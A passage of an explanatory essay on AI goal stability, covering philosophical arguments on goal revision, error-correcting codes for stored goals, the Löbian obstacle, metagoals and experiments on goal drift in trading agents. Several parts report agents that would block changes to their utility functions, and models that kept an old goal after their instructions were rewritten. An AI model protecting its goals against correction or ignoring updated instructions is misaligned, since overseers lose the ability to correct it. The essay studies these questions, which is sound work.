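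He answers with specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more definite. Happiness, for example, is so vague that deciding what it consists in is hardly different from choosing an end. This holds for Scrooge when he comes to prefer company to money, even if he always wanted happiness and has only found a better means to it. The standard for such decisions, he suggests, is coherence among all of one's goals, beliefs and plans. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres needs revising, and so does a goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist.

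Petersen then argues that such an AI might become ethical through reasoning. It already treats its future selves as partners in its projects. Because software can be copied, its future selves and its descendants are not sharply distinct, so it should treat descendants the same way. It is also a descendant of its designers' plans, so it should consult their purpose, and they wanted clips that hold paper. Their goals are not sharply separate from other people's, so it ends up looking for a policy that fits everyone's goals together. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He says goals simple enough to specify completely, such as a clip of an exact alloy, shape and size, may be an exception.

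The step back to what the designers wanted looks weak. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, but they use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their desires. An AI could likewise know exactly what its designers wanted and not care, unless it already had the goal of doing what they meant. But even without this step, an agent with a vague goal must decide what the goal means, and agents that start with the same words could end up acting very differently.

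### Whether a goal needs a justification

Totschnig goes further and argues that a sufficiently general AI could reject its original goal. The usual argument against this, which he calls the finality argument, is that a rational agent never changes its final goal. People seem to be counterexamples, but he accepts that defenders can plausibly reply that evolution and society left us with a jumble of motives, so a person who gives up politics for her family may never have had a single final goal.

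His main objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's goals as entirely separate from its beliefs. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal gives anyone a reason to pursue it only if some value supports it, and would drop a goal that no value supported. What it would want next depends on whether values come from the world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but he expects it to change its original goal in each case. He concludes that we needn't fear an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and can't hope for one that serves us forever.

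But an AI could understand all this without acting on it. It might know that no value supports making paperclips and still run a program that picks whichever action leads to the most clips. This knowledge could change the AI's goal only if it could affect the part of the program that sets the goal. That is impossible in the separate-file design, but it might well be possible in an agent that learned its values from human writing, in which people constantly ask whether their aims are worthwhile. So the argument makes goal change plausible for some designs, which is less than Totschnig claims.

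Dennis describes an intermediate design with a higher goal, such as serving humanity, that determines the lower ones. If the agent decides that the world has enough paperclips, the higher goal leads it to produce something else. She thinks most people would call this agent autonomous, even though its highest goal never changes. This design also answers Hume's dilemma, because the agent's real final goal was the higher one.

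### Why an advanced agent would have a fixed goal

Most of this discussion assumes an agent with a fixed final goal that directs everything else. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned this in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. In the usual picture, a "wrapper" with a fixed goal directs many capacities, such as inferring what people think or finding simple hypotheses, and nothing learned through them can change the goal. But nostalgebraist argues that everything useful the agent does comes from the capacities. Humans outstripped other apes without any apparent wrapper, and they often allow or even welcome changes in their goals. An agent that has a wrapper will want to keep it, as nostalgebraist accepts, but that doesn't explain how the agent came to have one.

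Rob Bensinger, who has worked at Yudkowsky's institute, replied to the post that goals probably start out unstable and become stable later, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future. He imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Alice turns a switch on, and the werewolf turns it off. Both waste effort, so Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf, or they could agree on a permanent compromise. Both would like stability but disagree about whose goals should be stable.

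If Bensinger is right, advanced agents will end up with lasting goals, but not necessarily the ones their designers gave them. The lasting goals will be those that result from the struggle or the bargain. In Yudkowsky's similar default case from 2008, values drifted for a period before they froze. The argument also assumes that Alice wants her present goals to prevail. Someone unsure whether her moral views are correct may not want to make them permanent.

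The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in another answer to the post, proposes that a learning system has a spread of values that depends on the situation and changes with experience. He gives the example of someone whose values tell her not to steal, not to kill and to be nice. These don't help her much in choosing a charity, so she considers classical utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce. It helps with charities but may also imply that she should steal in some cases. This conflicts with her older values, so she modifies the theory, restricts it to certain questions or gives it up. Pope thinks most systems capable of having values would do something like this. His argument is based on how learning works and uses people as the illustration, so it remains to be seen how far it applies to machines.

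A third reply to the post is that theorists study fixed goals partly because nobody can prove much about what a mind will do if it might rewrite whatever governs it. This explains why fixed goals are so common in the theory, but gives no reason to expect them in actual machines.

### Goals that provide for their own revision

Defenders of fixed goals can accept a great deal of learning if the goal itself refers to something the agent has to learn about. For example, if the agent's final goal is to do whatever its makers would want on reflection, learning about their wishes changes its plans but not its goal. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal was of this kind, but it used humanity's wishes instead of the makers'. Bostrom discusses a more formal version, based on a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one. It scores each action under every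 candidate function and averages the scores, weighting each by how probable it thinks that candidate is.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that every clip counts and a 40% chance that only usable clips do. It can make 1,000 usable clips, or 5,000 that are unusable because there is no paper left for them to hold. The first plan scores 1,000 and the second scores 0.6 × 5,000 = 3,000, so the agent prefers the second. If it then learns that the chance that every clip counts is only 10%, the second plan's score falls to 500 and the agent switches to the first. Its behavior has changed, but it still uses the same rule to weigh the two possibilities.

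This agent also wants to learn. If it could find out for certain which candidate was right before choosing, it would expect 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 3,400 clips, so it would give up as many as 400 clips to find out. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described would instead try to stop its utility function from changing as it learned, because it judges a revision by its current function, whereas this agent judges it by a standard that calls for revision.

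A goal could also allow for corrections from outside. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies goals under which an agent accepts updates sent through designated channels but may refuse others. The agent follows the plan that would be best if updates through those channels never took effect, so it has nothing to gain by blocking them.

These designs still need something that doesn't change. The uncertain agent needs a standard for judging which utility function is right, and Petersen points out that nobody knows how to specify one in detail. If the standard refers to what people would want on reflection, it depends on the concepts of a person, of wanting and of reflection, and any of these could change with the agent's model of the world. Making learning part of the goal leaves less for inertia to preserve, but an error in the part that stays fixed would affect everything else.

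### Whether endorsed revision is interference

Suppose a woman who cares about relieving people's suffering learns how much pigs suffer, and comes to care about pigs too. Nobody tampered with her, and she approves of the result. You could say that her values have changed, or that she always cared about suffering and has found out where more of it occurs.

If this counts as interference, then reflective agents' own reasoning can change their goals whenever they think. The inertia claim would then hold only for agents whose reasoning can't change their goals. To keep their goals, other agents would have to guard against good arguments as well as bad ones, much as Holton's smoker refuses to reconsider her resolution. They would then also keep any mistakes their makers had put into their values.

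If change through reflection counts as the same values at work, the claim that values persist covers reflective agents too. But the claim becomes much less useful for predicting what an agent will do later from what it wants now, because its "lasting" values might lead it to almost anything it could reason its way to. When Yudkowsky took this view in 2001, he had to leave open whether anyone could know that an AI's evolving philosophy would stay friendly.

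An agent's approval of each change to its values isn't enough to show that those values have lasted. Suppose an agent gives people's interests a weight of 100 and animals' interests a weight of 10. It accepts any well-argued revision of up to 5 points and treats larger ones as attempts to manipulate it. After 18 revisions of 5 points each in animals' favor, animals count as much as people. Each version approved the next, but the original would have rejected the full 90-point change if someone had proposed it all at once. In Everitt and colleagues' proof, each version judged the next by the original utility function, but here each version judges by its own revised values.

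The original might have been wrong to reject the final version. You could test this further by giving many copies of the agent the same facts and arguments in different orders. If they all reach the same values, the starting values and the evidence probably determined the outcome, and it makes sense to say the agent was working out the values it started with. If they reach very different values, and each is content with its own, then the order of their reading made the difference. That would be close to value drift, even though every copy agreed to every step. Copies might also agree because they are all persuaded by the same bad argument, so you would still want to know what the original thought of the result after seeing the whole argument.

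## Copying errors and the design of successors

An agent can also lose its values without learning or reconsidering anything, if its memory decays or its copies contain mistakes. And an agent that wants to improve may replace itself with a successor it has designed, which might have different goals. Premise 4 of the inertia claim is that neither process changes the agent's goals. Engineers have a very good solution to memory decay and copying mistakes, but designing a successor with the same goals is harder, even for an agent with every reason to keep them.

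### Keeping a record intact

Suppose an agent keeps its goal in a single file, and each step it runs carries a one-in-a-million chance that an error corrupts the file. The chance that the goal survives a million steps is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 37%.

Now suppose the agent keeps three copies. After every step it compares them and overwrites any copy that differs from the other two. It then loses the goal only if errors hit two copies in the same step. There are three pairs, so the chance per step is about 3 × 0.000001², or three in a trillion. Over a million steps, the risk is about three in a million.

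Most of this improvement comes from comparing the copies along the way. If the agent keeps three copies but compares them only at the end, each has a 37% chance of being intact, and the chance that at least two are intact is about 31%, which is worse than with a single copy.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the goal in a million steps |
|---|---|
| One copy | 63 in 100 |
| Three copies, compared only at the end | 69 in 100 |
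| Three copies, compared every 1,000 steps | 3 in 1,000 |
| Three copies, compared every step | 3 in 1 million |
| Five copies, compared every step | 1 in 100 billion |

So a digital record this durable needs repair for as long as it is kept. The repair takes only some extra storage and a comparison that a simple circuit can make without understanding the goal. Over shorter periods, a record may last without repair. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that advanced AI could preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, points out that normal hardware is already so reliable that only a few especially important applications use error correction.

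Storing whole copies is also wasteful, because an error-correcting code can protect the same information with less storage. Richard Hamming published a simple one in 1950. It takes four bits of data, a, b, c and d, and adds three check bits. The first check bit records whether the number of ones among a, b and d is odd or even, the second does the same for a, c and d, and the third for b, c and d. If a flips, the first two checks fail. If b flips, the first and third fail, and if d flips, all three do. If only one check fails, its check bit has flipped. Each single error produces a different pattern of failed checks, so the machine can identify the flipped bit and correct it. The check bits add 75% to the storage, whereas two extra copies would add 200%.

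Longer codes do better still. Forethought cites the noisy-channel theorem, which shows that, under certain assumptions, a fixed proportion of extra storage is enough to make the chance of error in a sufficiently long message as small as you like. The best codes now in use come close to the theoretical limit.

All these methods require the record to consist of separate values, such as zeros and ones. If the voltage in a memory cell drops from 1 to 0.9, the machine still reads it as 1 and can write back an exact 1. This rounding removes small errors before they can add up, so a digital record doesn't follow the random walk in the toy model of drift. A record that could take any value between 0 and 1 would have no fixed value to round to. Forethought doesn't expect this to be a problem, since almost all AI systems use digital numbers and digital computers can simulate analogue ones as precisely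 as anyone needs.

### Reliable computation

Errors can also occur when the agent reasons about how to pursue its goal, and an error in one step can carry over into the next. The simplest remedy Forethought describes is to break the computation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common result.

This requires little extra hardware because each additional piece divides the error rate by some factor. If that factor is ten, the agent needs only six more copies of each part to run a computation a million times as long at the same overall risk. In general, the number of copies needed for a computation of w operations grows in proportion to the logarithm of w, so the total work grows as w log w instead of w. Forethought takes this result from the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1950s and a later paper by Nicholas Pippenger, and adds that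 other schemes improve on it.

The comparison can also go wrong. If one device does all the comparing and has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of writing the same error into all three copies, the goal again has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. Giving each copy its own comparing device is safer, because an error in one device then damages only one copy, which the next comparison repairs. This reduces the risk of losing the goal over the million steps to about twelve in a million.

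### Errors that strike together

The figure of three in a million also assumes that errors in different copies are independent. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that ruins all three copies at once. Over a million steps, the risk of such an accident is about one in a thousand, more than three hundred times the risk from independent errors. Adding more copies in the same place would not reduce the risk of such an accident.

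Forethought thinks it is fair to assume that small hardware faults occur independently, but not that larger events do. If a meteor hits a computer, no error-correcting code can recover the data stored in it. Forethought therefore proposes keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that an accident destroys. Large accidents are rare and usually easy to notice, so the owners would have time to do this. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy every copy.

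But distance doesn't protect against every common cause. If all the copies run the same faulty software, the fault may corrupt them all in the same way. An intruder who can change one copy over a network may be able to change the rest. The agent can reduce the first risk by using software written by separate teams, and the second by keeping some copies offline, but the remaining risk would be hard to quantify.

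### Errors that the hardware doesn't make

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly. As Forethought says, it does not protect against changes that come from processing data correctly.

Suppose an agent runs on three computers that check one another at every step, and its values are spread through a network that keeps learning. If the agent reads something that makes it care less about honesty, all three computers process the same text and make the same adjustments, so the check finds no discrepancy to repair. If a stray fault had kept one computer's copy of the values from changing, the other two would have overruled it.

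Comparing judgements instead of bits might catch such changes. Forethought suggests giving many AI systems slightly different backgrounds, asking each for an independent decision and going with the majority. Suppose each of eleven systems has a 10% chance of having drifted far enough to decide wrongly. If they drift independently, the chance that at least six are wrong is about three in ten thousand. But if most of them have accepted the same bad argument, they will outvote the rest. Forethought claims only that this method removes drift that is effectively random.

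### When there is nothing to compare

Comparing copies works because the new copy is supposed to match the old one exactly. An agent that designs a better version of itself can't use this check, since the new version is meant to be different. It may use other algorithms, other concepts and another way of representing its goal, and so share almost no code with the original. The agent has to decide whether the new program still has the same goals.

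In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped for techniques that could keep an AI's values intact through a billion successive modifications. If each modification has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Raising this to 99% requires a risk of no more than about one in a hundred billion per modification. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low. Using three reviewers instead of one would help little if they all relied on the same mistaken theory of how minds work. A mathematical proof seems to offer the required confidence, because a correct proof from true premises stays reliable however often it is used.

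In his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky divided the task of building a friendly AI into three problems. One was to maintain a "well-specified abstract invariant", some feature of the goal system that stays the same however the AI rewrites itself. He called this "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and the hardest problem was to find a framework for an invariant that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. An AI that kept the goal of making people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also warned that people could destroy the human species by achieving provably stable self-improvement without understanding what their invariant would do.

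### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Each new agent is meant to have the same goals as the one before it. The most natural way to set this up runs into a serious difficulty, which they call the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

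Suppose an agent uses a proof system T, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it serves the agent's goal. The agent is considering whether to build a cleverer successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. Since the successor would be at least as careful as the agent, you might expect the agent to approve it. But it can't:

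1. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. If it could work them all out, it wouldn't need a cleverer successor.
3. It does know that the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
4. So the agent needs to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for actions it has not yet examined.
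5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T can already prove S itself.
6. The agent has no proof that the unexamined actions are safe, so it can't complete the argument.

The theorem is surprising, because people who use a proof system normally believe what it proves. It is easiest to understand when S is "0 = 1". T can prove that 0 is not 1. If it could also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could prove that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

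Löb extended this to every statement S. If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Reasoning inside T, we assume that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S", and it also proves that it proves L, so it proves S. By the hypothesis, S is then true. This argument proves "if T proves L, then S" in T, and since that is equivalent to L, T proves L. T can also prove that it proves L, so it proves S.

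An agent could use T to justify trusting everything T proves only if T proved every statement, including false ones.

The obstacle remains even if the agent wants to preserve its goals and the successor is in fact safe. It also doesn't cause the agent's goals to drift. If the agent insists on proof, it refuses to build the successor and keeps its present goals by staying as it is. Its makers, or the agent itself, then have to choose between forgoing the improvement and accepting something less than this kind of proof.

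### Too little trust and too much

An agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger proof system than its successor. For a proof system T, a stronger system can be made by adding an axiom schema stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent with the stronger system can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only a successor that uses something weaker than T. An agent that starts a hundred levels up can rewrite itself a hundred times, and each version can prove less than the one before. The method is therefore little use to an agent that aims to improve itself a billion times.

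Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out of levels. In one, the agents use an endless descending series of proof systems. But they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and their extension to agents that reason with probabilities was very crude.

Agents can also trust their successors too readily. In the procrastination paradox, an agent must press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will follow the same rule and act only if it has proved that the button will eventually get pressed. If the agent can rely on that proof, it needn't press the button on Monday. On Tuesday the new version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and no version ever presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive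 designs either fall into this paradox or can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. It argues that these difficulties matter beyond that model, and offers partial solutions.

The procrastinating agent never loses its goal. Every version of it wants the button pressed, so anyone checking for value drift would find none.

### Trust without proof

A person who hires a cleverer colleague judges it likely, without proof, that the colleague will act well. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities. One reason is that Löb's argument chains several steps without losing any certainty. If you are 99% sure of each of two premises, you can in general be only about 98% sure of a conclusion that needs both, and your confidence falls further as more steps are added.

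That removes the obstacle but doesn't show that such agents will trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some results of this kind. In the paper, one agent trusts another, or a later version of itself, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if each version of an agent with those properties trusts the later ones.

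Whether an agent tiles, meaning that it would choose to build successors with its own design, depends partly on how it makes decisions, even if its goals are perfectly clear. Suppose someone who can predict the agent's choices flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays out $100, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying just costs the agent $10. So before the flip, an agent that would refuse to pay after heads would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

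Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent following it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 and doesn't need to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, all at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided its success depends only on its behaviour, not on how it is built. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and so scores just as well. But they find this result unsatisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and so never has to trust a later one. Also, no real agent could work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

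Another version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's choices poorly coordinated with each other. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If, on the second press, it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4 on average and green $2, so it presses red. It might end up with $5 instead of $10, and it would do better to rewrite itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

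Demski and colleagues prove a tiling result for this version too, but only by assuming that such coordination problems don't arise. Each self-modification may change only one future decision and not cause further self-modifications. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have thought of it.

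This last assumption removes much of the difficulty of trusting a cleverer successor, because the agent already knows how well the successor will do. They say the assumption almost violates their own requirement that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. They describe their results as sketches and hope to do better with agents that are uncertain about the outcomes of their own calculations, as any real agent would be. The ban on long chains of modifications may be hard to lift entirely. At any given time, most of the consequences of an agent's permanent change to itself are still to come, so the agent can't learn from experience whether the change was a good idea.

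The results also show only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so they do not rule out a modification that scores exactly as well as making no change. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covered such ties, but it assumed that the agent always knows what each modification will do.

Demski and colleagues accept that tiling theorems are a long way from yielding much practical advice. Developers currently mostly train new models and then test them, and training can pass on traits that nobody chose to pass on.

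### Goals about how goals change

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024) proposes giving an advanced AI a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. He doesn't expect proof or fixed code to hold the AI's goals in place. He argues that its adaptable parts will find ways around any parts that designers make unchangeable, and that the AI might also persuade or bribe somebody to change them. He also doubts that a second AI could guard the first unless the guard had suitable motives of its own.

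In his simplest version, the AI compares its goals at regular intervals and tries to make each change smaller than the last:

d(next goals, present goals) < c × d(present goals, previous goals)

Here d measures how different two sets of goals are, and c is a number below 1. If c is 0.9 and the first change has size 1, the next is less than 0.9, the one after that less than 0.81, and so on. Even if every change goes in the same direction, the total can't exceed 10.

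The goals therefore stabilize, but they may end up as much as ten times as far from the original goals as they were after the first change. The metagoal makes later values more stable but does little to preserve the earliest ones.

Goertzel accepts that random influences will keep disturbing the goals, but he expects the changes to level off at a small, steady size. He compares the AI to a damped spring that receives random kicks. But this metagoal only limits the size of each change and does not pull the goals back towards a fixed point, as a spring does with its weight. Without that pull, the goals follow the random walk of the toy model and, given enough time, could drift any distance from where they began.

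Goertzel also makes a more mathematical argument, based on contractions. A contraction is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, so applying it repeatedly leads toward the same final point from any starting point. Goertzel describes the AI by a probability distribution over its possible states, including its goals, and argues that the metagoal makes this distribution change by a rule that is a contraction on average. If so, the AI should settle into a single stable pattern.

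The metagoal brings one agent's successive goals closer together, but a contraction has to bring *different* agents' goals closer together. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples could both follow the metagoal perfectly and become completely stable, while their goals remained as different as before. If the rule were a contraction, both would end up with the same distribution of goals regardless of what each originally wanted, which would be a bad result for anyone hoping to preserve a particular goal.

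Goertzel only sketches his proofs and gives several ways they could fail. The AI might devote too little effort to the metagoal, or a rare shock might greatly change its goals all at once. The measure d might miss a difference that matters. Self-modifications that the metagoal doesn't cover could weaken the metagoal over time, so in other versions it restrains changes to itself and to d. Goertzel doesn't claim a guarantee, and thinks the most one can reasonably seek is a way to bias the AI's development.

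Goertzel also proposes metagoals for an AI whose goals are supposed to evolve. In one, the goals may change by at most an amount k in each interval. The AI searches for acceptable changes, perhaps by simulating altered versions of itself, which would take far more computing power than early advanced AIs are likely to have. Goertzel expects this metagoal to give the AI a reason to stay simple enough to understand, because it has to predict its own altered versions. But limiting the change in each interval doesn't limit the total change, and the goals could still end up far from where they began, as they did for the agent that accepted only small revisions to its concern for animals. For uncertain situations, Goertzel suggests a mixed metagoal under which the AI goes back to keeping its goals stable.

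To preserve the original goals, a designer could write the metagoal so that the AI compares each new version with those goals instead of with the previous version. The AI would need an accurate record of the original goals, which error correction can maintain as long as someone keeps making repairs. It would also need a way to compare them with the goals of a successor that thinks in concepts the original lacked.

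## Measurements on present AI systems

A language model predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. A company that offers a model to customers can freeze the weights, which then persist by inertia, like any stored file. But the model's behavior also depends on its context, the text of the task so far, which it reads at every step. The context includes the model's instructions, messages from other people and a record of its own earlier actions. An agent built on a language model often has its goal only because somebody wrote it into the instructions.

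An agent's context grows as it works. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the agent, which also includes memory, tools and the software that keeps the model working through a task. They point out that an agent with memory is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody declares a change to it.

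A model with frozen weights might cut emissions as instructed at first, then chase profits after reading a hundred pages of complaints. Because its weights never changed, it was disposed from the start to cut emissions after a short context and to chase profits after a long one full of complaints. Such an experiment measures how well an instruction holds up against the rest of the context. To test whether a model's own dispositions last, researchers have to change the weights and see which dispositions remain.

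### A trading simulation

Arike and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund, and found more drift in agents that had spent longer on an instrumental goal. The system prompt, which is the operator's instructions at the top of the context, gave the model a goal such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the model looked up data and traded shares. Shares that suited the goal didn't suit a competing one, such as maximizing profits, so the model's trades showed which goal it was following. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and ran each test 20 times with different random choices.

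In one setting, the model receives 30 quarters of emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of successful competitors. No message orders it to change its goal. If it starts buying the wrong shares anyway, it also gets news articles that praise the fund's strategy. The drift score measures how much this pressure lowers the proportion of available money that the model puts into suitable shares. If the proportion is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

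When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable interpretation of a loose instruction. A human fund manager told to maximize profits might also assume that the clients' other wishes still count.

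The stronger prompt gave much less protection when the model had to change course. In this setting, the model first pursued profits, for example until the fund reached $5 billion, and then had ten quarters to return to cutting emissions. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially. GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits, without emails pressing it to continue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that counted as drift in 240 runs, some of which followed 64 quarters of pursuing profits.

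The models did worse at selling than at buying. A separate score measured how many of the old profit-making shares they failed to sell, and it was consistently higher than the score for purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares, but the longer it had pursued profits, the more of the old shares it kept, despite instructions to sell them. Old shares stay in a portfolio unless the agent acts, so an agent that buys the right shares but neglects to sell the wrong ones may still have its goal and be pursuing it carelessly.

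GPT-4o mini seems to have lost the goal itself. At the end of the runs that combined a change of goal with pressure, the team asked each model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of these runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless word repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. When they instead replaced the models' past actions with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that a model tends to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in its record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence only suggestive.

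If the explanation is right, some of the good results are also in doubt, because a model that has bought low-emission shares for 20 quarters can keep buying them by repeating its earlier choices, whether or not its instructions still influence it.

### Taking over from an agent that had drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how well a model keeps to its goal from its tendency to repeat its own earlier behavior. They repeated the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. They also changed the score so that a model could recover from earlier mistakes. The new score is 0 when all the money is in shares that suit the goal, 0.5 when the money is split evenly between suitable and unsuitable shares, and 1 when it is all in unsuitable shares.

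The models were told to maximize profits and pressed for 30 quarters to care about the environment instead. All the newer models stayed at zero drift apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted, as before.

The team then gave each newer model the record of one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble realigning the portfolio with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

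In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record included 32 quarters spent pursuing another goal. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently returned to a score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done.

Here GPT-5.1 repairs the portfolio after noticing that it departs from the goal. Like the models in Dongre and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5.1 can reread its original instructions, so the experiment shows only that some models are good at returning to a goal that somebody else stores for them.

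In another test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters, and the team then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions but left the record of past trades in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well. Judging these models only by whether their goal lasted would be misleading, because the ones that failed to notice or obey a new instruction would score best. Menon and colleagues don't know whether those models overlooked the new instruction or disobeyed it. If they overlooked it, the old goal lasted through inertia. It would be self-protection only if they disobeyed in order to preserve the goal, and nothing in the results suggests that.

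Obedience to the system prompt doesn't predict resistance to drift very well. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had drifted easily in other tests. The Gemini models, which had switched goals reliably, mostly followed the user.

The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which a model orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. The model is instructed to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from the administration press it to put the sickest first. When newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to deviate noticeably from the instructions. The team suspects that sorting a queue is easier than running a fund.

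### Whether leaving an instruction is losing a value

When a model drifts from its instructions and starts putting the sickest patients first, it may be acting on a concern for sick people that it learned in training and that the instructions overrode for a while. If so, it drifted from the instructed goal because a trained value persisted. Menon and colleagues mention such biases as one possible reason the two simulations gave different results.

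Arike and colleagues found hints of the same thing. The messages that worked best appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are standard aims of training. For example, an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand. The models also gave up pursuing profits more readily than they gave up cutting emissions. The team couldn't say whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages urging them away from profits were just more persuasive.

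These experiments therefore provide evidence about instruction following but very little about final goals. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in a prompt, and they advise against using their simulation to compare later models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their longest runs had a little over 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while some tasks that agents already perform take millions.

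### The pull towards pretraining

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to explain why a little further training can undo the fine-tuning so easily. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

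Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. The program has limited capacity, so it does best overall by fitting the largest body of data well. According to their theorem, when new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older body of data worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the size of that body. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches much further.

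The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues describe as their main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it were trained on all the data at once, whereas developers train it on one dataset after another. A model trained on the fine-tuning data last might retain it better than the theorem implies.

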